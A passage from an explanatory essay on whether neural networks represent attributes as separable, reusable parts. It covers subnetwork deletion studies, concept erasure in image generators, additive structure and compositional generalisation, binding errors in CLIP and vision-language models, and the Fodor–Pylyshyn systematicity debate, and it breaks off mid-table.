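
Mask values of exactly 0 or 1 are hard to train, so each value is computed as σ(βs), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a trainable score s. During training, β increases until nearly every value is close to 0 or 1.

They then measured accuracy on two sets of pictures, one where the odd picture breaks only the *inside* part of the rule and one where it breaks only the *contact* part. If the subroutines are separate, the *inside* subnetwork should do better on the first set, and the network without it should do better on the second. If the network learned only the combination, its accuracy should be the same on both.

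### Where the subroutines came apart

In all 16 combinations of task, network and subroutine, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own subroutine than on the other one. Deleting them had a significantly selective effect in only eight.

| Subroutines in the task | Network | Subroutines with a selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Inside and contact | ResNet50 | Neither |
| Inside and contact | Wide ResNet50 | Contact |
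| Inside and number | ResNet50 | Both |
| Inside and number | Wide ResNet50 | Neither |
| Contact and number | ResNet50 | Contact |
| Contact and number | Wide ResNet50 | Contact |
| Subject and verb | BERT-Small | Subject |
| Noun and pronoun | BERT-Small | Both |

A result of "neither" is not good evidence of entanglement. With only three trained copies per image task, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The test also uses the difference between two accuracies, which is close to zero both when a deletion harms nothing and when it harms everything.

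Lepori and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 computes contact in a small subnetwork and number more diffusely. The sizes of their masks don't fit this explanation well, because in two of the three copies the contact masks kept 6 to 8 million weights, while the number masks kept fewer than 0.7 million. Deleting the few weights in the number masks may have left others that could still compute number.

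Because the researchers trained the masks, a mask might create a subnetwork that the original network never used. They checked this by training masks on ResNet50 and BERT-Small networks with random weights. These subnetworks also did better on their own subroutine, and for ResNet50 the advantage did not differ significantly from that in trained networks. A subnetwork's performance on its own is therefore weak evidence about how the full network works.

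Deletion was more informative. In random ResNet50s it reduced accuracy to chance on both subroutines, and in random BERT-Small networks it often harmed the wrong subroutine. The trained networks differed significantly from the random ones in seven of ten comparisons. The exceptions were both subroutines in ResNet50's inside-and-contact task and *number* in its contact-and-number task.

Even this comparison probably favours the trained networks. For each trained network and subroutine, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one that gave the most selective deletion on validation examples. They reused the same settings on the random networks. The results show how well the best mask can separate two subroutines, and a typical mask may do worse.

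Lepori and colleagues also compared the masks for one ResNet50 trained on *inside* and *number*. They measured overlap as the number of weights the masks share divided by the number that at least one mask keeps. Three masks for *inside* overlapped by 96% to 99% in each layer, while three for *number* overlapped by 13% to 52%. Between the two subroutines, the overlap was 3% to 12% in most layers and up to 32% near the output. This last comparison used only weights kept by all three masks for each subroutine, which leaves relatively few for *number* and limits how large the overlap could be.

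Pretraining made deletions more reliably selective in BERT-Small but had no clear effect in ResNet50. This may not reflect a difference between language and vision, because BERT-Small's pretrained weights came from general language training, whereas the researchers pretrained ResNet50 only on pictures from their own tasks. Two of the three pretrained BERT-Small copies failed to learn the singular version of the noun-and-pronoun task.

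### Separate weights can feed a shared number

Deleting the weights for one subroutine without harming another shows that the two use separable weights, but their results may still be inseparable in the activation vector. For example, if one part of a network outputs 1 when a shape is inside another, a second part outputs 1 when the shapes touch, and the next layer stores only the sum, then a sum of 1 could come from either part.

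| Picture | Inside detector | Contact detector | Stored sum | Sum after deleting the inside detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and touching | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Touching only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inside only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the deletion, the network still detects when a picture breaks the *contact* part of the rule, because the sum falls from 1 to 0, but not when it breaks the *inside* part, because the sum stays at 1. The network therefore passes the test in *Break It Down*. But the original sum is 1 both for pictures with only *inside* and for pictures with only *contact*, so no edit to that number could remove *inside* and keep *contact*.

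A network might use the same early weights to detect edges for both shape and layout, then store the two attributes in separate entries of a later vector. Deleting the early weights would damage both attributes, but editing that vector could remove either one alone.

### Choosing better parts

Training can affect how much abilities share weights. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and a(a + b), with and without a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They estimated how much each weight mattered to each rule and scored how far the important weights specialised in one rule. In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the median score was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The rules still shared weights much more widely in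 the first block.

*Break It Down* also kept only the weights that mattered most to one rule, which preserved much of the accuracy on that rule and reduced accuracy on the others. This half of the test is weaker because it doesn't show that deleting those weights would spare the other rules.

A deletion can also fail because individual neurons or weights are the wrong parts to delete. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which process their input one time step at a time, on 11 tasks. They tried to disable one of two unrelated tasks without harming the other. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how selectively each deletion harmed the task it targeted.

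In networks whose neurons use the tanh function, deleting individual neurons scored 0.00. Deleting subspaces at right angles to each other scored 0.37, and allowing other angles raised the score to 0.47. The study deleted these from the activations at every time step, not from the weights, but measured the network's behaviour in the same way. It also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models, but tested those separations only by finding similar items in each subspace, without deleting anything.

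*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides weights more flexibly than a mask, which has to keep or delete each weight whole. The method writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, so several components can share a weight. It looks for components such that any input needs only a few of them, and the output stays nearly the same when any combination of the rest is removed, even one chosen to disrupt it as much as possible.

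This is a stricter requirement than finding one mask that works. In a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, the components that the method found in attention layers usually spanned several attention heads, so deleting whole heads would have cut across them. The study did not test whether two attributes of the same thing can be removed separately.

### Making an image generator forget a concept

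Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. Concept erasure edits such a model, usually by changing its weights, to stop it from producing certain content, such as sexual images or copies of an artist's style. Researchers judge the result by the pictures the edited model produces.

Many methods redirect the unwanted concept to a replacement, called an anchor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, describe the general aim as making this sum small:

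difference between the new response to "cat" and the old response to the anchor + λ × difference between the new and old responses to other concepts

The anchor can be another concept or an empty prompt, and λ sets how strongly the edit protects everything else. When the anchor is another concept, the edit is more like replacing the original concept than removing it. Tests of erasure also tend to compare alternatives, such as cats and tigers, rather than two attributes of one object.

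### How erasure affects neighbouring concepts

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts. It tests four kinds of neighbour:

- Visually similar objects, such as tigers after erasing "cat".
- Artists with similar styles, such as Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh.
- Concepts from the same category, such as guppies and koi after erasing "goldfish". The benchmark calls this group "subset-superset".
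- Concepts that people commonly pair, such as the moon after erasing "sun".

The researchers applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated ten images for each of at least ten prompts per concept. They then used CLIP, the image-and-caption system from the experiment on shape and layout, to check whether each image showed the requested concept. The table gives the percentage that did. A successful erasure should lower the percentages in the second column and leave the others unchanged.

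| Method | Erased objects | Visually similar objects | Similar artists | Commonly paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

UCE did the least damage but also left the erased objects recognisable most often. Incomplete removal can therefore make concepts look more separable than they are, as in the tests on activation vectors. But the amount of erasure doesn't explain all the damage. Receler and AdvUnlearn erased objects about equally well, but accuracy on neighbours in the same category fell from 92.1% to 36.7% with Receler and to 60.1% with AdvUnlearn. With MACE, accuracy on these neighbours was 66.9%.

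Images can be classified correctly and still be of poorer quality. Amara and colleagues also scored images for visible flaws using a model trained on human ratings, where higher scores mean cleaner images. After UCE erased "cat", the score for images of related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, a slightly larger drop than with MACE or AdvUnlearn. The 11 participants in a study preferred the original model's images to UCE's for overall quality and lack of distortion.

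For a third measure, a language model answers questions about whether the image matches the prompt. For concepts that should have survived, the score fell from 77.6% to 74.3% with UCE, 67.9% with MACE and 68.6% with AdvUnlearn. All three falls were statistically significant, though much smaller than those for the erased concepts.

The researchers then tried to protect neighbouring concepts by adding some, such as "tiger" and "panther", to the list of things to preserve when they erased "cat". The neighbours improved but still had visible flaws, and cats gradually reappeared. We would expect this if the model uses shared components to draw cats and tigers, but it could also mean that the editing methods aren't precise enough to change one without the other.

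### When an attribute loses its object

The SEE benchmark comes closer to the removal test because its prompts combine an object with attributes, as in "small red metallic chair". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested six erasure methods on 5,056 such prompts, built from 79 objects. Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from 92.2% to between 53.3% and 66.9%, and it fell more for concepts closer to the erased one. After "blue couch" was erased, for example, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

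Another test in the same paper used prompts with two objects, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. Erasing "couch" should ideally leave an ordinary plant and no couch. Instead, the attribute often moved to the other object, so the plant turned blue. The second object had the wrong attribute in 35.0% of the original model's images and in 52.1% to 61.1% after erasure.

This side effect isn't clear evidence that the model stores couches and blueness together. The word "blue" still affected the picture after the couch was gone, which suggests that the colour survived. The edited model failed to link the colour to its object, but the original model already made that mistake in about a third of its images.

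### How much of the damage comes from the edit

Researchers can separate the model's contribution from the method's by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the editing procedure. Zhang and colleagues did this for ten concepts, varying only the anchor. Anchors unrelated to the target suppressed it strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. Anchors that overlapped with the target did less damage but erased it less well. Anchors that shared the target's category but lacked its defining features gave the best compromise.

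They used this finding to choose anchors automatically and to add similar concepts to the list of concepts to preserve. The next table shows averages for nine objects erased with an editing method called SPEED.

| Choice of anchor | Images still showing the target | Accuracy on close neighbours | Accuracy on unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9% | 91.4% | 94.6% |
| General concept, such as "sky" | 35.6% | 91.6% | 94.6% |
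| Chosen by SELECT | 0.5% | 92.5% | 97.0% |

Better erasure did not require more damage to neighbouring concepts here. A language model suggested both the concepts to protect and the neighbours to test, so the two lists may overlap, which would inflate the neighbours' accuracy. Even so, the anchor had a large effect, so damage under one procedure is weak evidence that the model can't separate two concepts.

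Results from EraseBench also suggest that the erasure procedure affects how well other concepts survive. When Amara and colleagues erased a concept together with its synonyms, images of visually similar concepts scored 78.3 for freedom from flaws, compared with 71.9 when they erased the concept alone. If the flaws came only from components shared between concepts, erasing more related concepts should not have reduced them. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also warns that using reference images to guide an erasure can suppress unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose.

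Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, attribute much of the damage to overlapping features. Their method edits activations rather than weights. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for the unwanted content, temporarily deletes them, and identifies the harmless features whose activations change most. It then subtracts only the part of the unwanted direction that is at right angles to those harmless features.

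When applied to nudity in Stable Diffusion, this reduced the number of exposed body parts a detector found from 646 to 5. The score for how well images matched ordinary captions hardly changed, going from 31.34 to 31.33. On a measure of how far the images had shifted from the original model's, this method scored 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the next best method. Removing only part of the direction was therefore enough to suppress the content.

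The tests of image quality used general captions of everyday scenes. Erasure tends to do the most damage to concepts close to the erased one, so testing close neighbours, such as swimwear or classical sculpture, would better show whether the method protects them.

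## Whether separable attributes generalise to new combinations

A network may store colour and shape separately for every picture it has seen and still fail on a new combination, such as a blue sphere. Productivity depends on handling new combinations, so testing a network on them measures productivity more directly than removing a constituent does. In controlled experiments, networks handle new combinations well only after training on most of the possible combinations, and by then their vectors are close to sums of reusable parts. However, when a picture contains several objects, simple sums like these can't record which colour belongs to which shape.

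### Vectors as sums of parts

A set of vectors has additive structure if every vector is the sum of one part for each attribute and a mean that all the vectors share. For coloured shapes, this means

vector for a red cube = common mean + red part + cube part

The red part must be the same in every red object. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) give this definition in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* and also require the parts for each attribute to add up to zero, so that only one set of parts fits. In this invented example, the common mean is (4, 3).

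| Picture | Common mean + colour part + shape part | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (4, 3) + (1, 2) + (2, −1) | (7, 4) |
| Red sphere | (4, 3) + (1, 2) + (−2, 1) | (3, 6) |
| Blue cube | (4, 3) + (−1, −2) + (2, −1) | (5, 0) |
| Blue sphere | (4, 3) + (−1, −2) + (−2, 1) | (1, 2) |

Any three of these vectors determine the fourth. Adding the blue cube to the red sphere and subtracting the red cube gives (5, 0) + (3, 6) − (7, 4) = (1, 2), which is the blue sphere. The red and cube parts cancel, leaving the mean, the blue part and the sphere part.

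Additivity also allows one part to be replaced while the other is kept. The red cube minus the blue cube is (2, 4), and so is the red sphere minus the blue sphere, because the shape part cancels in both. Subtracting (2, 4) therefore turns a red object blue, whatever its shape. Trager and colleagues prove that vectors are additive exactly when the difference between two of them never depends on what they have in common. Removing the colour part without replacing it leaves (6, 2) for both cubes and (2, 4) for both spheres. The removal test is meant to detect this result, in which the colour slot is empty and the shape remains.

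### Passing the removal test without additive structure

Attributes can be separable without being additive. For example, the earlier vectors with a composite symbol pass the removal test. Their three numbers encode shape, layout and the combination of the two. The horizontal oval is (1, 1, 1), the vertical oval is (1, −1, −1) and the horizontal rectangle is (−1, 1, −1). If the vectors were additive, the vertical rectangle would be (−1, −1, −3), but it is (−1, −1, 1).

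This can make a network fail on the new combination. Suppose a layout probe trains on the first three pictures and, as is common, settles on the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Its score is

−shape + 2 × layout + combination + 1

which is 3 for both horizontal pictures and −3 for the vertical oval. For the vertical rectangle, the score is 1, so the probe calls it horizontal. In the additive example, a colour probe trained without the blue sphere would add the first number to twice the second. It would get 15 for both red objects and 5 for both blue ones, including the new one.

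### Variety of combinations and amount of data

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh tested how training data affects a network's accuracy on new combinations of attributes. They arranged two attributes with n values each in a grid and trained on k combinations per value. With three colours, three shapes and k = 2, for example, a network might train on red circles and squares, green squares and triangles, and blue triangles and circles. The other three combinations would appear only in the test. Other attributes, such as position and rotation, varied freely and were not labelled.

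The researchers trained a residual network from scratch with one linear readout for each attribute. The images included coloured handwritten digits, simple 2D and 3D shapes, and animals against different backgrounds. They reported scores from the stage of training with the best test results.

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on familiar combinations but fell sharply on new ones, by around 78% for digits. In every dataset, accuracy on one attribute fell much less, by 3% to 17%. A network can therefore classify one attribute reliably in new combinations and still misclassify the other.

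Training on more pictures of the same combinations barely improved accuracy on new ones. With n = 3 and k = 1, accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% below accuracy on familiar ones even with four times as much data. That test is harsh, though, because each colour appears with only one digit, so a model cannot learn from any number of such pictures whether a label refers to the colour or the digit. Photographs of objects with n = 3 and k = 2 provide better evidence, and extra data did not help there either.

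Training on a greater variety of combinations improved accuracy on new ones. With 60,000 pictures of coloured digits, accuracy rose from 66.0% when the network had trained on 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when it had trained on 80%. Accuracy also rose when there were more colours and shapes but each one appeared in the same number of combinations, even though the network then trained on a smaller share of all possible combinations.

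Uselis and colleagues measured additive structure with R², the share of the variation in the vectors that sums of parts can explain. R² is 1 for the red and blue objects above and 0.67 for the ovals and rectangles. The results fell into three rough phases.

| Combinations seen in training | Linear probes trained on all combinations | Network's accuracy on new combinations | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
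| Under 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Little |
| About 25% to 75% | About 100% | 60% to 80% | Starting to emerge |
| Over 75% | About 100% | Over 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle phase, linear probes can read both attributes from the vectors almost perfectly, but the network's own readouts often fail on new combinations. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the network can handle new combinations if the probes were trained on every combination. The table doesn't prove that additive structure causes generalisation, since greater variety might improve both independently.

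A wide variety of combinations is hard to obtain outside the laboratory. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, Uselis and colleagues found that most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the rare or missing pairs.

### Why a few combinations can be enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's vectors are already additive, a readout needs only two combinations per value to classify all the others perfectly. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80.

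In the proof, each combination gives one equation. For red cubes, the average vector minus the common mean equals the red part plus the cube part. Two combinations per value give 20 equations for the 20 unknown parts. These equations would still hold if one vector were added to every colour part and subtracted from every shape part, but requiring the parts for each attribute to sum to zero rules this out. Adding colour and shape parts in new pairs then gives the vectors for the unseen combinations.

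The theorem also requires the colour and shape parts to lie in different directions. Suppose red and blue were 1 and −1, and cube and sphere were 2 and −2, all on the same line. A red cube would be 3, a red sphere −1, a blue cube 1 and a blue sphere −3. These representations are additive, but no threshold separates red from blue.

The theorem covers learning to read a representation that is already additive, but not how a network learns to form one. The networks trained from scratch needed more than three quarters of the combinations before their vectors became strongly additive.

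An ordinary training method may also fail to find the readout that the theorem guarantees. Suppose the common mean is zero, red is (1, 0), blue is (−1, 0), cube is (0.6, 0.8) and sphere is (−0.6, −0.8), so the colour and shape directions have a cosine of 0.6. The method chooses the colour boundary that is farthest from the nearest training examples. If the red sphere is missing from training, this boundary is where the first coordinate is 0.6, halfway between the red cube at 1.6 and the blue cube at −0.4. The red sphere is at 0.4, so it is classified as blue. If the blue sphere is missing instead, the same method classifies all four combinations correctly.

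Right angles between attributes prevent this kind of failure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) study attributes with two values and linear readouts trained in the usual way. They prove that a readout can classify every combination correctly, and assign the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on, only if the vectors are additive and the attributes are at right angles. They call this strict standard an idealisation, and a network that generalises well from one particular training set need not meet it.

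### How additive pretrained networks are

Networks trained on large image collections have some additive structure. In the scaling study, Uselis and colleagues estimated what each attribute value contributes to the representation, using two combinations per value, and then used these estimates to classify new combinations. The best network exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one attribute in every dataset, but no network was perfect. CLIP did best on colour, while DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, did best on attributes such as shape and scale.

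They also trained probes on the networks' vectors for some combinations and tested them on others, much as Lovering and Pavlick tested probes on unseen classes. The next table gives accuracy on invented shapes in different colours. Each attribute has 14 values, so chance is about 7%.

| Pretrained network | Linear probe, 25% of combinations seen | Nonlinear probe, 25% seen | Linear probe, 93% seen | Nonlinear probe, 93% seen |
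|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, ImageNet | 59% | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| Residual network, DINO | 60% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| Vision transformer, DINO | 68% | 70% | 86% | 95% |
| Vision transformer, CLIP | 61% | 64% | 76% | 84% |

Pretraining helped, since all of these networks did better than one trained from scratch, but it didn't remove the need for varied examples.

In the 2026 paper, Uselis and colleagues found R² values of 0.4 to 0.6 for pretrained networks, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Networks with higher values were more accurate on new combinations in all three datasets. The average cosine between directions for different attributes was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. These results fit the theory, but they come from comparing whole networks that differ in many other ways.

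### Ideal words in CLIP

In the earlier study, Trager and colleagues looked for additive structure in CLIP's caption vectors. To find the part for "green", they averaged the vectors for captions such as "a green bike" and "a green house", then subtracted the mean of all the caption vectors. They called the results ideal words, and proved that these averages give the closest additive approximation to any set of vectors.

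An approximation always exists, but it may not be good enough to use. MIT-States is a set of photographs labelled with an adjective and a noun. Full captions require 28,175 vectors, one for each pair, and with them CLIP chose the right pair for 7.7% of pictures. With sums built from a set of 360 ideal words, it chose the right pair for 11.5%. On a set of shoe photographs, ideal words did slightly worse than full captions, at 10.8% against 12.4%. The sums therefore preserved most of CLIP's ability to use these labels, although its accuracy was low with either method.

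Averaging can also remove a constituent. CLIP tends to confuse the type of bird with the background in Waterbirds images. Trager and colleagues averaged the caption vectors for each type of bird over land and water backgrounds, which leaves a label with no particular background. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 64.6% on the worst combination of bird and background, and from 84.4% to 88.0% on average.

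In some phrases, part of the meaning belongs only to the combination, as with Keil and Wilson's arctic bicycle. In "a green house", for example, the noun changes what "green" means. When Trager and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" instead of the phrase, "green" referred to the colour, because its ideal word was averaged over several objects.

A poor choice of directions can hide additive structure. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's average vectors for colours and shapes were roughly at right angles and combined well. Directions found without labels often detected individual concepts but did not combine. For example, adding one such direction for white birds to one for small birds did not give a direction for small white birds.

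### When a picture contains two objects

All these tests concern one object at a time. In a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, a system must also track which colour belongs to which shape, a task called binding.

Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, compared the two situations using three shapes in eight colours. CLIP had to pick the right description from five, so chance was 20%. With one object, it scored 92.4% on the combinations reserved for testing. These combinations were new to the models that the researchers trained, but perhaps not to CLIP, whose 400 million training images may have included red cubes, for example.

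With two objects, the wrong options included swaps such as "red sphere" and "yellow cube". CLIP's accuracy fell to 27.0%, 7.2% and 31.4% on the three groups of combinations. A system that detected only which colours and shapes were present could rule out two of the five options and score 33% by guessing among the other three. CLIP's errors fit this description, because in 98% of them it got either the colour or the shape right. Further training raised accuracy to 86.9% on the training combinations but lowered it to 0.25% on the reserved ones.

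Later work showed that CLIP's vectors contain more information than these scores suggest. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed the failure. CLIP scored between 50% and 56% when choosing between a correct caption and one with the colours swapped. They then trained a separate linear probe for each shape to predict that shape's colour in a scene with two objects. On pairings absent from the probes' training data, accuracy was 95% to 99% for images and 99% to 100% for captions.

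Chance is a poor baseline here because a probe that knew only which two colours were present could guess correctly half the time. As a stricter comparison, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes in a scene. Probes on these encoders reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for captions, well below the probes on CLIP. So CLIP encodes which colour goes with which shape, but it does so differently for images and captions, and comparing the two directly fails. Applying a learned linear transformation to the caption vectors improved the matching.

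### Why simple sums lose the pairing

The invented vectors show why binding is difficult for an additive system. Suppose the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its objects:

red cube + blue sphere = (7, 4) + (1, 2) = (8, 6)

blue cube + red sphere = (5, 0) + (3, 6) = (8, 6)

Both scenes contain one red, one blue, one cube and one sphere part, so their vectors are identical and no probe or later layer could distinguish them.

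CLIP's scene vectors are close to sums of object vectors. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that such sums explained at least 75% of the variation for images and 90% for captions. They also edited scene vectors by subtracting one object's vector and adding the vector for the same object with one attribute changed, such as its colour. Probes decoded the edited CLIP scenes correctly 94% to 99% of the time. Since probes can recover which colour goes with which shape, the object vectors must contain something beyond a colour part and a shape part.

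If red and cube are coded as 1, and blue and sphere as −1, a third number equal to colour × shape can supply what is missing.

| Scene | Object vectors | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube and blue sphere | (1, 1, 1) + (−1, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Blue cube and red sphere | (−1, 1, −1) + (1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, −2) |

The third number distinguishes the scenes, but the same kind of number caused the layout probe to get the vertical rectangle wrong. Exact additivity makes new combinations easy to handle but makes binding impossible. A network that needs both must therefore depart from additivity in a way that extends to new combinations.

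CLIP doesn't seem to have learned a general rule for combining attributes into object vectors. Uselis and colleagues could not capture this mapping with a simple network, and they suggest that CLIP comes close to memorising individual objects. They also trained smaller transformers from scratch on artificial scenes, and these did learn a general rule when the training covered enough combinations. The smaller models combined attributes by multiplication and could bind them in objects that were not in their training data.

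### Interference in newer models

More recent models that answer questions about images also make binding errors. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL2.5 and Gemma 3, three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They found a direction for each colour by averaging vectors from simple pictures and subtracting the overall mean. Replacing one colour's direction with another's in the models' representations of photographs changed the reported colour in 85% to 96% of cases.

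In the models' vectors for 36 coloured shapes, two objects were more similar if they shared a colour or a shape, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. Judged on single objects, colour and shape look like reusable parts.

The researchers then showed the models 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each picture, they found the shape whose vector was most similar to the target's. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations of −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. For example, a model shown a purple star and a blue heart could report a purple heart that wasn't there.

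Savietto and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between overlapping vectors. On this view, the overlap that lets a model treat all purple things alike also makes them easier to confuse. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they compare averages over groups of trials, which hides much of the variation between pictures. Pictures with more shapes are also more likely to contain a close match, so part of the effect may come from the number of shapes.

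### What removal from a single object cannot test

When a picture contains only one object, a network does not have to bind colour to shape, because if it represents *red* and *circle*, the circle must be red. A network that only lists the attributes present could therefore pass the removal test perfectly, because deleting *red* from the list leaves *circle*. With two objects, however, the list would not record which colour belongs to which shape.

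A removal test for binding would need at least two objects, such as a coloured circle and a coloured square. Researchers would remove the circle's colour, then check that they can no longer decode it with probes but can still decode the circle's shape and both attributes of the square. Deleting colour in general would fail this test because it would also erase the square's colour. Researchers could use the probes that Koishigarina and colleagues trained for each shape.

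Editing CLIP's scene vectors changes one object's colour and leaves the other object unchanged. This is close to removing one constituent and testing whether the others survive, but like other replacement methods, it doesn't test what happens when the colour is removed and nothing replaces it.

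## What the results imply for explaining productive combination

The argument that entanglement makes productivity hard to explain works well against a network that keeps an unrelated code for every combination, but less well against one that mixes its parts by a regular rule. A network can also pass the removal test without being able to form new combinations.

### From entanglement to productivity

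Lovering and Pavlick state the argument briefly. Spelled out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A productive system can combine "oval" with indefinitely many other constituents, including ones it has never met together with ovals.
2. The system is finite, so it can't store a separate representation for each combination.
3. It must therefore build combinations from parts that it reuses, and "oval" must contribute the same thing to each one.
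4. If "oval" contributes the same thing everywhere, it is possible to remove the layout from "vertical oval" and leave "oval" intact.
5. In this network, removing "vertical" always damages "oval".
6. So the network has no single "oval" that combines with every layout, and reusable parts can't explain whatever productivity it has.

The claim that the system can form indefinitely many combinations is an idealisation, since a person can use only a finite number in a lifetime. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend it by pointing out that people understand longer sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that limited memory keeps them from using all they know. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had objected that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that the difficulty can't come from nesting as such,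 because people easily follow other nested sentences, such as the one about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

Their defence is persuasive for language, but the image experiment had only 18 classes, and a network can easily store 18 composites. Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas discuss a similar case in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, a language with just four sentences, which is probably implemented most efficiently as a list. Entanglement in a network that needed only 18 combinations is therefore weak evidence about what networks can do when there are too many combinations to list. Ten attributes with ten values each would be a better test, because those 100 values make ten billion combinations.

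Fodor and Pylyshyn ask only that a word make "approximately the same semantic contribution" wherever it occurs, but they reject anything as loose as a family resemblance. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had suggested that comparing a can with and without coffee gives one representation of coffee, and comparing a man with and without coffee gives another. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that if "slower than" means only similar things in "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris", it may not follow that turtles are slower than Ferraris. It isn't enough for both relations to be transitive, because "furrier than" is transitive too. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, but nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris.

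Researchers can now make Smolensky's comparison on activation vectors. Trager and colleagues proved that vectors are sums of parts exactly when changing one part makes the same difference to the vector in every context. Uselis and colleagues found that the pretrained image networks they measured were only partly additive, which puts those networks between the two positions.

It is harder to defend the inference that a constituent can be removed because it contributes the same thing, since this depends on what counts as a part of a composite.

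### Parts that are present and do causal work

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". One writes P on a tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The symbol A is literally part of the longer expression on the tape, whereas in the network it is part of the first node's label but not of the node itself.

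A single rule covers every conjunction on the tape, while the network needs a separate connection for each. A network could therefore infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". It could even simplify premises with three or five parts but not those with two or four. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that no mind has gaps like these, and that a theory of the mind should explain why.

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, first published in 1990, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) set the strict condition that a constituent must be present whenever the composite is. If a system can represent "brown cow" without producing a "cow" symbol, that symbol can't affect what the system does next. They also required systematicity to follow from the kind of system it is. Building a network that handles both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" doesn't explain systematicity if an equally good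 network could handle only one of them. Hadley pointed out that if their analysis is correct, probably no other network of the time would do any better.

Ablation can test whether a constituent has a causal role. The image networks failed this kind of test, but swaps in language models often changed the intended answer and left most of the others unchanged.

Ablation cannot show that systematicity had to arise, because it is done on networks that have already been trained. Symbolic systems may not meet that standard either. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who defend Fodor and Pylyshyn, concede that someone could contrive a symbolic system in which one name can only come first and the others can only come later. They answer that such a system needs an extra rule, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This gives them an advantage, but it does not show that they must be systematic.

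### Smolensky's roles and fillers

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a vector can represent who does what. Each position in a structure, such as the one who loves, is a role, and whatever occupies it is a filler. Each role and each filler has its own vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector binds the two, producing a table of numbers called a tensor product. The sum of the tables for all the bindings represents the whole structure.

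Suppose that John is (2, 1), Mary is (1, 3), the lover's role is (1, 0) and the loved one's role is (0, 1). Without the verb, "John loves Mary" becomes a table with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). "Mary loves John" has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the table preserves the order. Taking the dot product of each row with a role vector gives the vector of whoever fills that role. The lover is removed by subtracting from each row its component along the lover's role.

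The next table compares these roles with a pair that has a cosine of 0.6.

| Role vectors | Rows for "John loves Mary" | Lover, read with the lover's role vector | Loved one, read after removing the lover |
|---|---|---|---|
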